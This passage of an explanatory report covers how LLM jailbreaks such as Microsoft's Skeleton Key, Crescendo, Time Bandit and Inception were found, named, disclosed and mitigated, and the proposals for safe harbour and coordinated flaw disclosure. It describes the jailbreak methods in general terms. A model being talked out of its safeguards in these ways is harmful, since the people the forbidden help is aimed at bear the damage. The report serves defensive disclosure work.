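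Microsoft did not rate the severity of Skeleton Key either. In the guide, Microsoft had argued that a jailbreak technique has no severity of its own. A harmful answer that only one user sees is a limited incident, but the same technique is more serious if it makes a system take automated actions or show harmful content to other people. Security Boulevard wrote that Skeleton Key gives an attacker complete control of the model, though the same article quotes Microsoft as saying that the jailbreak does not involve taking control of the system.

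### The defences and PyRIT

Microsoft says that once Skeleton Key has worked, the model can no longer distinguish forbidden requests from others. Most of the defences in the report are therefore outside the model. One filter checks what the user sends, and another checks what the model produces. A separate AI system, unaffected by the attacker's instructions to the model, monitors for patterns of abuse. Microsoft also advises customers to write a system message telling the model to resist attempts to undermine its rules. This is probably the weakest of the four defences because it relies on the model under attack.

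Microsoft reported that it had used Prompt Shields, its filter for incoming text, to block the technique on the models it manages on Azure. It said it had also changed the software behind its Copilot assistants, but did not describe the change. Microsoft did not date any of this work in the report, so it is unclear whether its own customers had protection by the time of the talk or the podcast.

The report also mentions, in parentheses, that Microsoft had added Skeleton Key to PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), a free program that Microsoft had released in February 2024 so that companies could find weaknesses in their own AI systems by attacking them. With the update, a bank could, for example, test whether Skeleton Key worked on its customer chatbot, and test again after adding a filter. Outsiders had more need of such tests because the report gave no success rates.

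Anyone can download PyRIT, including attackers. Microsoft was more open than Anthropic, which had withheld its code for many-shot jailbreaking two months earlier. For Skeleton Key, the tool added little risk, because the attack is a few lines of text that a person can type by hand, and the screenshot and the podcast had already revealed most of what the tool contained for this attack. Releasing the automated version of Crescendo was a bigger step, because it conducts a whole conversation that an attacker would otherwise have to steer.

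### How long the other developers had

In April 2024, Microsoft described sharing information about new threats as one of its commitments on its security blog. In the June report, it says it shared the research with the affected companies "before publication". It gives no date or length of time, and neither do Security Boulevard or SecurityWeek.

"Publication" could refer to the talk, the podcast or the report. Security Boulevard wrote that Microsoft informed the other companies before disclosing the details publicly. Taken literally, that means before 19 June, when Russinovich's explanation came out. But the article appears to paraphrase Microsoft's report and doesn't mention the podcast, so it isn't independent evidence. It is unknown whether Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere knew about the jailbreak before Russinovich raised it at Build.

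The known dates set an upper limit on how much notice companies had. If Russinovich found the technique on 21 April, the earliest likely Sunday, no company can have had more than about a month's notice before the talk, 59 days before the podcast or 66 days before the report. Even if Meta had supplied Llama 3 early and the tests had begun on 1 April, the maximum before the report would be 86 days. OpenAI had 90 days to deal with the training-data flaw in 2023, and the companies that were told about Crescendo had three months. The notice for Skeleton Key was shorter than either, and possibly much shorter, because Russinovich also needed time to try the other models.

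OpenAI had even less time to respond for GPT-4o, which it released on 13 May, eight days before Build opened. Unless Microsoft had the model before its release, which is possible given how closely the two companies worked, OpenAI can't have had much more than a week's warning about it before the talk. Microsoft may even have tested GPT-4o after the talk, since the tests ran until some point in May.

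A short embargo was defensible here because developers can filter hosted models quickly, and other people were likely to think of a jailbreak that one man found in an evening. Its weakness is that nobody outside these companies can check how long it lasted. Microsoft promised "suitable time" on 4 June without defining it, and Russinovich had already spoken about the technique on stage by then.

### Microsoft as finder and seller

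Microsoft had several interests in this case. Its own staff found the flaw, it had to protect its Copilot assistants and the models it managed for Azure customers, and it sold protection against such attacks. The report recommends Azure AI Content Safety, which includes Prompt Shields, for filtering input and output. Its example of abuse monitoring is also an Azure service, and it refers readers to Microsoft's own guidance on system messages. A later section on building AI products on Azure recommends more Microsoft tools, such as Azure AI Studio and Microsoft Defender for Cloud.

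A company in that position gains if the threat looks serious and its remedy looks effective, and the report doesn't give the jailbreak's success rate or the rate at which Prompt Shields stopped it. Microsoft told customers that the filter could "detect and block" the attack, but not how many harmless requests it blocked by mistake.

The choice of models also favoured Microsoft, because all seven came from other companies. Microsoft had its own small language model, Phi-3, and the guide had praised Phi-3's increased resilience after work by Microsoft's red team (the staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses). The report does not mention whether anyone tried Skeleton Key on Phi-3. The one model it credited with resistance, GPT-4, was also the model that Russinovich said users could get free through Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft announced that it had updated its own products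 but did not report whether any of the other six companies had fixed theirs.

The outside commentary also came from an interested party, IBM, which competes with Microsoft. Brodsky wrote in IBM's article *When AI chatbots break bad* that the approach was less novel than it might seem. The same article quotes Chenta Lee, IBM's chief architect of threat intelligence, who called Skeleton Key unique because it requires several interactions with the model. But Crescendo, which Microsoft had published in April, also works over several turns, so this can't be what set Skeleton Key apart. Microsoft itself stressed a more convincing difference, that the user can make forbidden requests directly.

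Several points count in Microsoft's favour. Its report named two OpenAI models as vulnerable, which was awkward for Microsoft because its business depended heavily on OpenAI's models. Prompt Shields were on by default for models that customers used as a service through the Azure catalogue. Other suppliers could build the same kinds of filter, and PyRIT was free. The claim that the attack worked on so many models is also easy to believe, because the AI Safety Institute had found similar weakness in the models it tested that spring.

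Conflicts like this are common in software security, where companies that sell protection regularly publish flaws in other companies' products. Readers can usually check such a claim by testing the flaw on an old, unchanged version of the program. For Skeleton Key, they could do that with Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R Plus, which were both available for download. The other five models ran only on computers that the developers or their partners controlled, and Microsoft had already warned those developers. Someone who tried the jailbreak on Claude 3 Opus in July 2024 and failed could not have told whether Anthropic had since blocked it or Microsoft had overstated how well it worked in May.

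## Why jailbreak techniques change names

Microsoft explained why it chose the name Skeleton Key, but not why it dropped Master Key. Its report attributed the new name to the technique's "full bypass abilities" and mentioned the old one only in parentheses. A week earlier, Russinovich and his host had used "Masterkey" on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast without discussing the name. The Build talk came before the change, so it can't have explained it. ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* repeated Microsoft's reason for the new name but didn't explain why the old one was dropped.

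That reason fits either name, since a master key also opens every lock in a building. Any explanation of the switch is therefore an inference, and the most likely one is that another group of researchers was already using the earlier name for a jailbreak project.

### A name already in use

In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) described a system that trains a language model to write jailbreaks for commercial chatbots. The team came from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and three other universities. They presented the paper at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading security conference, in February 2024, three months before Build. The trade publication AI Business (2024) had already covered the work in January.

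Microsoft's Master Key was a single jailbreak that a person could type by hand, while the academic MasterKey was a program for producing new jailbreaks. But both worked on chatbots from several companies, and a reader who saw the name in a headline could easily have confused them.

Microsoft also had reason to know about the academic work, because its Bing Chat was one of the targets. Deng and colleagues say they informed the service providers, so somebody at Microsoft probably received a notice. That notice may have used a different name, and there is no evidence that it reached Russinovich. Perhaps he chose Master Key without knowing about the paper, and a colleague noticed the clash while preparing Microsoft's written report.

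Skeleton Key wasn't a new name either, which counts against this explanation. Since 2015 security researchers have used it for malware that lets an intruder log in as any user on networks managed with Microsoft's Active Directory. Still, that malware has nothing to do with chatbots, so the overlap was less likely to mislead anyone looking for a jailbreak.

### From Jailbreaker to MasterKey

The academic paper's name had changed the year before. Deng, Liu and colleagues posted the first version online as *JAILBREAKER* (2023) on 16 July and replaced it with *MasterKey* (2023) on 25 October, although the abstract on that version's web page still calls the system Jailbreaker. By the time of the conference, the abstract also used the name MASTERKEY, and the subtitle had changed slightly. In every version, the main result was that 21.58 per cent of the system's attempts succeeded, so the team had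 apparently renamed the system without changing what they claimed for it.

The researchers didn't explain this change either, but the July version links to a project website with "ndss-masterkey" in its address. So they already had the later name and the conference in mind when they published the paper as Jailbreaker.

The team may have used two names because of the conference's rules on anonymous review. NDSS did not tell reviewers who had written a paper, and it asked authors to make a reasonable effort to hide their identities. It discouraged authors from posting a paper online during the review but did not forbid it. If the team submitted the paper as MasterKey and posted it as Jailbreaker, a reviewer who searched for the title would have been less likely to find the authors' names.

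The dates fit a submission to the autumn round of NDSS. The deadline was 28 June, 18 days before Jailbreaker appeared, and NDSS sent out its decisions on 13 September, six weeks before the title changed. The paper's catalogue number also points to the autumn round, because papers from the summer round have numbers beginning with 23 and the number for Deng and colleagues is 24188.

This is only an inference, and the disguise would have been weak, since a reviewer who opened the online version could have seen the website's address. The team may also have been undecided between two names. If the inference is right, the name changed because of a conference's submission process, and the change is not evidence about the jailbreaks or how developers responded to them.

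### Other reasons for dropping Master Key

Master Key may have been a working name. In the podcast Russinovich spoke of "what we ended up calling Crescendo", which suggests that he and his colleagues named that technique some time after they discovered it. But he had used Master Key in front of a conference audience, and Microsoft's episode notes repeated it in June, so the name was already public by then. Master Key could also have been a working name that was dropped because of a clash with another name, since a company that reviews a provisional name before publication will probably search for earlier uses of it.

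Microsoft may also have thought the new name more accurate. A locksmith makes a master key for a building's owner, whereas a skeleton key is filed down to get past locks it wasn't made for, which fits "bypass" slightly better. The new name also sounds more sinister, and Microsoft stood to gain from publicity because it sold filters against such attacks. But there's no direct evidence for this motive, and the change lost whatever recognition the talk had earned for the old name.

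The least convincing explanation for the new name is that the scope of the claim changed. Microsoft named more vulnerable models in the report than Russinovich had in the podcast, but both names imply a key that opens everything, so the longer list didn't require a new name.

### What a change of name costs

Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on language models. In April 2025, its entry *Automated LLM Jailbreak Framework* (2023) gave the title of the Singapore paper as Jailbreaker but called the system "MASTER KEY" in the description. Microsoft had used the same two-word spelling for its own technique, so someone looking for the jailbreak from the Build talk could have mistaken this entry for Microsoft's. A search for "Skeleton Key" would have found neither the academic system nor the podcast.

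Name changes also make counting unreliable. A researcher listing published jailbreak methods might enter Jailbreaker, MasterKey, Master Key and Skeleton Key as four methods, when there are only two. Merging the two "master key" entries would leave three, one of them combining two different projects. Even ordinary software flaws are hard to count. CERT/CC points out that a single report may cover several vulnerabilities, and that an identifier may refer to the report, a database entry or the flaw itself.

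The most serious problem is uncertainty about fixes. When Microsoft announced that its Prompt Shields filter could block Skeleton Key, a customer who had watched the talk needed to know whether this included Master Key. Microsoft answered that question in a parenthesis. A developer could hardly have given such a clear answer about the academic MasterKey. AI Business reported that the system could write new jailbreaks even after developers had patched their chatbots, so a developer claiming to have "fixed MasterKey" could mean only that it had blocked the examples it had seen.

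Keeping the same name wouldn't entirely solve this problem, because a developer might block one wording of Skeleton Key and miss another. An announcement of a fix is useful only if the developer says which versions it tested.

### Do memorable names attract too much attention?

Software researchers have for years given the flaws they find dramatic names, sometimes with a logo and a website. The best-known early example is Heartbleed, a severe flaw found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention*, CERT/CC answers "Maybe" to the question of whether such names are good or bad for security. It says that a flaw with a brand name is no more dangerous "in any technical sense" than one without, but that the attention a name attracts can force a vendor to move staff from other flaws to the famous one. It adds that press coverage is often out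 of proportion to a flaw's severity.

Help Net Security's *How mainstream media coverage affects vulnerability management* draws on interviews that Claire Tills of the security firm Tenable held with security chiefs and analysts. It describes executives and board members who read about a flaw and demand immediate action, even when their security teams have more important work.

Red Hat, which supplies Linux software to businesses, judged that only two of the branded flaws of 2020 needed extra explanation for its customers. It also doubts that names speed up repairs. A scan in 2017, three years after Heartbleed was publicized, still found more than 200,000 vulnerable devices. In 2016 the discoverer of a flaw called Badlock ran a marketing campaign before releasing the details, and other specialists were scornful when the flaw proved much less serious than advertised.

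This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Red Hat judged flaws by their effect on its own products, and it had argued against branding since 2015. We can't tell from the Heartbleed figure how many devices would have remained vulnerable if the flaw had been given only a number. A proper test would compare named and unnamed flaws of similar severity, since researchers presumably save names for discoveries they consider important. Neither Red Hat nor CERT/CC made that comparison.

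Developers had no common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks until 2026. Skeleton Key received wide coverage in the technology press, but in 2024 there was no shared standard for judging whether it deserved more coverage than Crescendo.

### Notes, numbers and neutral names

The easiest remedy is to add a short note giving the former name, as Microsoft did. This removes most of the confusion for readers of the later document, but it doesn't help someone who finds only the earlier one unless the company also adds the new name there.

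Companies that track hacking groups have a larger version of this problem, because each firm gives the same group a different name. TechRadar's *Are we making hackers sound too cool?* reports that Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike have agreed to align their lists of names. Jen Easterly and Ciaran Martin, former heads of the American and British cyber security agencies, welcomed the agreement but thought the naming system needed more fundamental reform.

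A permanent identifier is more reliable than a note. Promptfoo's entry for the Singapore paper kept the identifier 14eef659 when the listed title changed from Jailbreaker to MasterKey, so old references to the entry still lead to the right paper. The contents of an entry can still change, however. The 2025 version listed five affected models at the top, but by August 2026 only three were listed there, although Bard and Bing Chat were still named further down. Promptfoo also warns that its identifier is not an official CVE identifier.

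Microsoft would have found it hard to get a CVE number for Skeleton Key. Vendors can number only flaws in their own products, as CERT/CC's *What is CVE?* explains, so Microsoft couldn't have issued one number covering six companies' models. It would have had to ask MITRE or another authorised body, which would have had to accept that a jailbreak shared by seven separately trained models was a single flaw. Readers may also take a CVE number as a sign that a flaw is serious, though the number is meant only to identify the flaw.

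MITRE also runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems that lists jailbreaking a language model as one technique. This entry helps classify an incident, but it is too general to show whether two named jailbreaks are the same, because Crescendo and Skeleton Key would both fit under it.

In 2020, CERT/CC tried to replace dramatic vulnerability names by launching Vulnonym, an automated Twitter account that gave each CVE number a random two-word name. SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities* explains that the program used the Cantor depairing function to split a whole number into two, which selected an adjective and a noun from word lists. In its usual form, the function splits 18 into 2 and 3, and no other number gives that pair. CVE-2020-16006 became "Privileged Ukulele".

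The generated names were not always neutral. One flaw in Chrome for Android became "Brisk Squirt", and Ctrl.blog complained in *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* that the program produced sensational and suggestive names of its own. If someone found a name offensive, CERT/CC would delete the word and generate another name, so the scheme could cause renamings. Leigh Metcalf, the CERT/CC analyst behind it, expected researchers to keep choosing their own names and said the experiment tested only whether words were easier to remember than numbers, according to Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020). The scheme would be of little use for most jailbreaks, since they have no CVE number to convert.

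Descriptive names are another option. In 2015 The Christian Science Monitor reported a proposal to name software flaws according to the World Health Organization's new rules for naming diseases. The WHO wanted to prevent names from causing harm, as when Egypt ordered the slaughter of 300,000 pigs in 2009, believing this would stop swine flu. Anthropic's "many-shot jailbreaking" is a descriptive name that is hard to confuse with anything else.

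But a descriptive name can reveal how a jailbreak works before the developers are ready. A specialist would get a strong hint about the method from "Many-shot" but almost none from "Master Key". If a researcher wants to mention a technique in a talk and explain it a month later, an uninformative name is safer, provided that the full report also uses it.

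## 2024 and 2025: proposals for reporting rules and the first public notes

In early 2024, the large AI companies' rules discouraged outsiders from looking for jailbreaks. Their terms of service include a usage policy that lists what users may not do with the model. Someone who asks for instructions for making a weapon breaks the policy even if they only want to see whether the model refuses, and the company can close their account or take legal action. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the leading companies' terms ruled out independent testing for most sensitive flaws.

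The companies' security programmes offered little help because jailbreaks often fell outside the scope of their bug bounties, the document that normally tells outsiders which flaws a company will accept. Cattell and colleagues note that Microsoft's programme excluded prompt injections unless the attacker reached another user's privileged information, and that OpenAI's dealt with flaws in infrastructure, the software around the model. A researcher could therefore break a company's rules to find a jailbreak and then learn that its security programme did not accept such reports. In August 2024, Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* reported that technology companies had no standard way to accept such findings, and that many of the reports they did receive described tricks that few people would ever stumble on.

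Longpre and colleagues describe the effects on researchers, who didn't know whether to warn a company before publishing, how far in advance to do so, or whether to release their prompts at all. Some told only a few close contacts what they had found. Others chose milder tests than they thought the subject deserved because they feared losing an account they needed for other work. Researchers with friends at a company seemed to have a better chance of a reply.

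The evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, with no count of how many people had these problems. For its claim that companies closed accounts without warning or appeal, the paper cites an article by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen. That article is about plagiarism by image generators rather than jailbreaks, and Southen also co-wrote the paper.

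### Safe harbour from lawsuits and from bans

Longpre and colleagues asked the companies for two promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, meaning that the company would not take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow its vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules for outside testers. They based "good faith" on a definition that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2022, which requires testers to be trying solely to investigate or correct a security flaw, to work in a way designed to avoid harm, and to use the results mainly to improve safety. They widened this definition from security flaws to any behaviour that the company's usage policy normally forbids, so that it covered jailbreaks.

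The second proposed promise was a technical safe harbour, which would stop the company from suspending researchers' accounts. A company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers get protected accounts, so that it couldn't favour researchers friendly to it. Alternatively, it could keep its ordinary enforcement and offer a transparent appeal to anyone who lost an account during research.

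Both methods try to distinguish a researcher testing for a jailbreak from a person who wants the forbidden answer. The two may type exactly the same thing, so the company has to learn something about the person. Advance approval avoids interruptions but probably suits academics better than hobbyists, who may have no institution to vouch for them. Anyone can appeal, but a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

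The legal promise also depends heavily on what the disclosure policy requires. If a company's policy forbade publication without its consent, its safe harbour would protect only people willing to keep quiet. The policy would then be close to an unsigned NDA.

### The Copyright Office's decision

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the Copyright Office reviews requests for temporary exemptions. An exemption already covers good-faith security research, but AI researchers worried that it didn't extend to tests for bias or harmful output.

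In the 2024 round, a petitioner requested an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which represents security researchers' interests, and a group of academics that included Shayne Longpre wanted the exemption to cover all research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. NTIA, the federal agency the Copyright Office must consult, supported them.

Supporters of the exemption argued that account requirements, query limits and the safeguards themselves were all technical barriers that researchers often had to get past. Their evidence included the Singapore team's MasterKey paper and the automated jailbreaks that Zou and colleagues had published in July 2023. Opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that the exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it. Opponents also argued that the real obstacle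 for researchers was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office can't override.

Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, largely accepted this last point. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she concluded that the research probably did not infringe copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption for two reasons. First, an exemption wouldn't stop a company from closing accounts, limiting queries or changing a model halfway through a test. Second, on the evidence before her, researchers who got past a hosted chatbot's safeguards did not appear to circumvent an access control as section 1201 defines it. She cited Longpre and colleagues against the academics' own case, because their paper acknowledged that a legal safe harbour does not prevent account suspensions.

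The Librarian of Congress issued the final rule on 25 October 2024, according to Mondaq. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office stressed that refusing the proposed exemption for AI security research was no judgement on the policy behind it. She said the request was "simply not within the scope of 1201". Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act.

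The refusal was better news for researchers than it sounded, because if her second reason is right, typing a jailbreak into a hosted chatbot doesn't violate section 1201 and nobody needs an exemption to do it. However, she based that view on what she called a limited record. It doesn't bind a court as a ruling would, and a company could still sue for breach of its terms. Her first reason supports the technical half of the safe harbour proposal, because only the company that runs a hosted model can promise not to ban someone from it.

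The U.S. Copyright Office also quoted Longpre and colleagues as saying that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's downloadable models, because researchers could run them on their own computers and had no account to lose. Outsiders were therefore testing hosted models less than they otherwise would have, although far more people use those.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits and bans still has to persuade the developer that the report matters. Cattell and colleagues proposed a procedure for this called coordinated flaw disclosure. They judge a flaw against a model's intent and scope, so the developer first has to publish both in an extended version of the model card, the document that describes a model to its users.

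The intent section states what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible. The scope section lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within about a year. The card has to describe the whole system, including its filters. For example, a language model might be able to produce hate speech, but the developer promises in the card that a filter blocks it. A jailbreak that gets hate speech past the filter would then be a flaw anyone could report.

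The finder submits sample inputs, the outputs the system should not have produced, and an argument that these outputs violate the card. The developer first checks whether the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and contradicts the stated intent. It can reject the report or ask for more data, for instance if it suspects the finder picked a few failures from thousands of successes.

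A finder who disagrees with the developer can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the developer doesn't want to show the finder. If those data don't refute the report, the panel can recognise the flaw, which starts the repair process. Cattell and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, someone whose report a vendor rejects can only go public and hope for support. They also wanted the system to keep the samples from each accepted report and rerun them periodically, since a problem fixed in one version of a model can return in the next.

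The repeated tests would help show whether a fix for a jailbreak had lasted. But the developer writes the card, so a company could declare jailbreaks a known problem that it doesn't expect to solve this year, which would put every report of one out of scope. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse card, such as Mistral's for its base model, excludes many flaws. They propose that any sufficiently common use of a model should be in scope, even if the developer didn't list it. This would help someone reporting bad legal advice, but probably not someone reporting a jailbreak that the company had openly excluded.

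### The DEF CON exercise

The idea had a large trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, the separate model that filtered its inputs and outputs. The organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims and jokingly told the audience they would find nothing wrong. The participants produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

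A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, its partner on safety, judged whether each reported problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts.

The judging was difficult from the start. The panel had 200 reports, and McGregor and colleagues compare each one to a small scientific paper in need of peer review. The panel ran quick checks first and sent most reports back at that stage. The most common reason was that the participant had shown one example of a known type of failure, while the panel wanted evidence that the system failed systematically. In several other reports, the written argument didn't match the recorded data.

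On the first day of the event, the panel added a $50 award for interesting single prompts alongside the $500 award for systematic failures, so that beginners wouldn't give up. Participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks at $50 each. By that evening, the panel had ruled that jailbreaks no longer qualified for the smaller award and that anyone reporting one had to show a more general failure.

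One participant, a security engineer, began with single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The $50 award helped him, but he was frustrated again when the panel stopped giving it for jailbreaks, his speciality. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to collect enough evidence to win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He won $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without both the early $50 awards and the later, stricter rule.

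The panel also discovered a mistake of its own while reading the reports. WildGuard was supposed to block harmful requests, but the event's version only sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore. This made the system easier to jailbreak than the panel had expected, and participants had no way of knowing about it. Many of the reported flaws in the filter were therefore partly due to how the organisers had connected it.

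Even a reproducible answer could be hard to classify. Whether an answer is harmful may depend on what the user intends to do with it, and some material is illegal in one country and ordinary in another. The submission software did not let participants label outputs as safe or unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues consider the most valuable feature it could have had. It offered automatic scoring instead, which confused people more than it helped.

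The exercise uncovered jailbreaks that the Allen Institute hadn't accounted for. When a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, the panel changed the model card to rule out that use. Developers can use the distinction between a single failure and a systematic one as a workable test for jailbreak reports. But many participants needed personal coaching from the judges to meet that test, which would be hard to provide for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

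The event did not test two important parts of coordinated disclosure, Cattell's independent panel and the embargo. The judges came from the developer's own safety programme, with volunteers to speak for the participants, and there was no embargo because everything happened in public on an unusually open model. McGregor and colleagues say that what to disclose, and when, "remains an open question".

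### Time Bandit

Three months after DEF CON, David Kuszmar found a jailbreak in ChatGPT-4o, later known as Time Bandit, that exploits the model's confusion about which historical period a conversation is about. His attempts to report it show what could happen to someone who found a jailbreak but had no contacts at a large developer.

Kuszmar tried to contact OpenAI directly but couldn't reach anyone, according to an article by the news site BleepingComputer that Digitpatrox reposted. OpenAI took outside reports through Bugcrowd, the company that runs its bug bounty, but he thought the flaw and the information it could reveal were too sensitive to give to a third party. A jailbreak might well have been out of scope anyway. He then contacted CISA, the FBI and other government agencies but got no help. He told BleepingComputer that for weeks he felt as if something were crushing him to death.

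SC Media reported that Kuszmar eventually filed a report through VINCE, the online system that CERT/CC uses to tell companies about flaws. CERT/CC, which did help him, was also a third party, but it had no commercial relationship with OpenAI. It received financial support from CISA, one of the agencies that Kuszmar says didn't help him.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) notified OpenAI of the jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and published its note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. The note reports that CERT/CC staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT deleted the prompt and displayed a notice that it violated the usage policy, but answered it anyway. Apparently one safeguard detected the violation but could not stop the model from replying, much as happened with WildGuard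 at DEF CON.

CERT/CC also states that OpenAI had "mitigated" the problem, but doesn't explain how or when, or say whether anyone retested the jailbreak afterwards. It quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who thanked the finder and said the company was constantly making its models more robust, but didn't claim to have fixed this jailbreak. Further down in the same note, CERT/CC lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says it has received no statement from the company.

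The note is weak evidence that the jailbreak was fixed but much better evidence that it was disclosed, because an organisation other than the finder and the developer had reproduced it and recorded when the developer heard about it. Microsoft's Skeleton Key report included no such date. Kuszmar's experience is one case, known mostly from his own account, but it supports what Longpre and colleagues had written ten months earlier about people without connections.

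### A standard report for every affected developer

In the spring of 2025, Longpre and others published a broader proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. More than 30 researchers signed it, including some who had found the ChatGPT training-data flaw in 2023, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Longpre called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West". According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), someone who finds a flaw usually either emails the developer privately and the report disappears, or posts the flaw on social media to shame the company. Longpre objected that neither approach guarantees a repair.

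The group first recommended a standard report form, accompanied by rules of good faith such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy. The form borrows the common elements of software flaw reports, so that a developer can reproduce the problem and judge how urgent it is. DEF CON had shown the need for such a form, since participants there had to learn by trial and error what the judges wanted. Second, the group repeated the call for legal and technical safe harbours.

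The group's third proposal, a Disclosure Coordination Center, was new. It would pass reports to companies and keep a public account of known flaws and the developers' responses. Ruth Appel, one of the lead authors, told Stanford HAI that flaws are often "transferable", meaning that a weakness in one system may also exist in others trained on similar data or built in a similar way. Someone who reports such a flaw only to OpenAI leaves other companies' users exposed, and OpenAI has little reason to alert its competitors. Anthropic had proposed in 2023 that developers share such information with each other, but its plan did not include outsiders.

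Jailbreaks support this argument well. Crescendo and Skeleton Key each worked on models from several companies, and Microsoft had to contact each one itself. A small team would find that far harder, and a central office could do it once for everybody. But the office would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that many companies hadn't yet blocked, so a leak would be serious.

When Stanford HAI reported on the proposal in April 2025, the team was building a prototype website for the form and discussing a trial of the centre with possible partners. More than a year later, in July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced a working system called FLARE-AI, though at first only a few organisations received its reports. A month after that, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026)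 said that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

### CERT/CC's note on eight services

CERT/CC was already doing part of the proposed centre's work. On 25 April 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a note on two more jailbreaks, one from Kuszmar and one from Jacob Liddle. The first, which Kuszmar named Inception, relies on imaginary scenarios, and the second on questions about how the model ought not to answer. The note lists eight services as vulnerable to the first and all but Meta's as vulnerable to the second. Each jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on every service it affected.

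| Company | Date of notice | Days before publication | Reply recorded in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Statement of 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April 2025 | 17 | None |
| Microsoft (for Copilot) | Not listed | Unknown | Not listed |

Notice can be uneven even when a professional coordinator handles it. X had 17 days, a third of the time OpenAI had, and the note doesn't explain why X was told later. Perhaps CERT/CC only discovered later that Grok was vulnerable, or had trouble finding the right person to contact. It evidently preferred a single publication date to giving each company equal notice. That is sensible when the same text works on every company's model, because publishing for one company would expose the rest.

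According to the CERT Coordination Center, various companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. The note doesn't name them, and its company-by-company section contains a statement only from DeepSeek. A business that had built a product on Gemini or Claude could not tell from the note whether Google or Anthropic had done anything. Like Microsoft's list of seven models for Skeleton Key, the note's list of eight services gives no success rates.

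### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

DeepSeek objected in its statement. Its staff had apparently received an example in which the model seemed to reveal its system prompt and internal parameters. They concluded that the model had made these up and that no real information had leaked. They therefore regarded the report as "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, but promised to keep improving the model's protection. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the two jailbreaks but still included it in the lists of vulnerable services.

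DeepSeek has a good case, since jailbreaks don't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability well, as Microsoft's account of Skeleton Key had already shown. The DVD and Blu-ray licensing bodies similarly argued to the Copyright Office that getting past a model's guardrails gives the user no additional access to the underlying work. Developers also expect language models to make some mistakes, and a security team that treated each one as a vulnerability would never get through them all.

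CERT/CC conceded part of this in its note, rating the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own". It argued that they were still vulnerabilities because they defeated the safeguards of every affected service, and a determined attacker could use them to get help with weapons, drugs, phishing or malware. It said that such an attack was more likely because the same text worked on so many services, which also pointed to a systemic weakness. The victims would mostly be people who had never used the chatbot, and a definition limited to damage to the system excludes them.

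DeepSeek seems to be right about the narrow definition if its staff were correct that nothing leaked. But the definition doesn't settle whether a developer needs to hear about a jailbreak, and DeepSeek thanked CERT/CC for the report. Cattell and colleagues use the broader term "flaw", which avoids most of the argument. The DEF CON judges required failures to be systematic, which addresses the worry about endless trivial reports. Their test would exclude one lucky prompt but almost certainly include a method that works repeatedly on eight services.

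Companies used the label "vulnerability" to decide which reports their security programmes would accept. A company that doesn't regard jailbreaks as vulnerabilities can give them a separate reporting address with its own staff and rules. Kuszmar looked for such an address at OpenAI in November 2024 and didn't find one.

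## How conference dates and review rules set the timing

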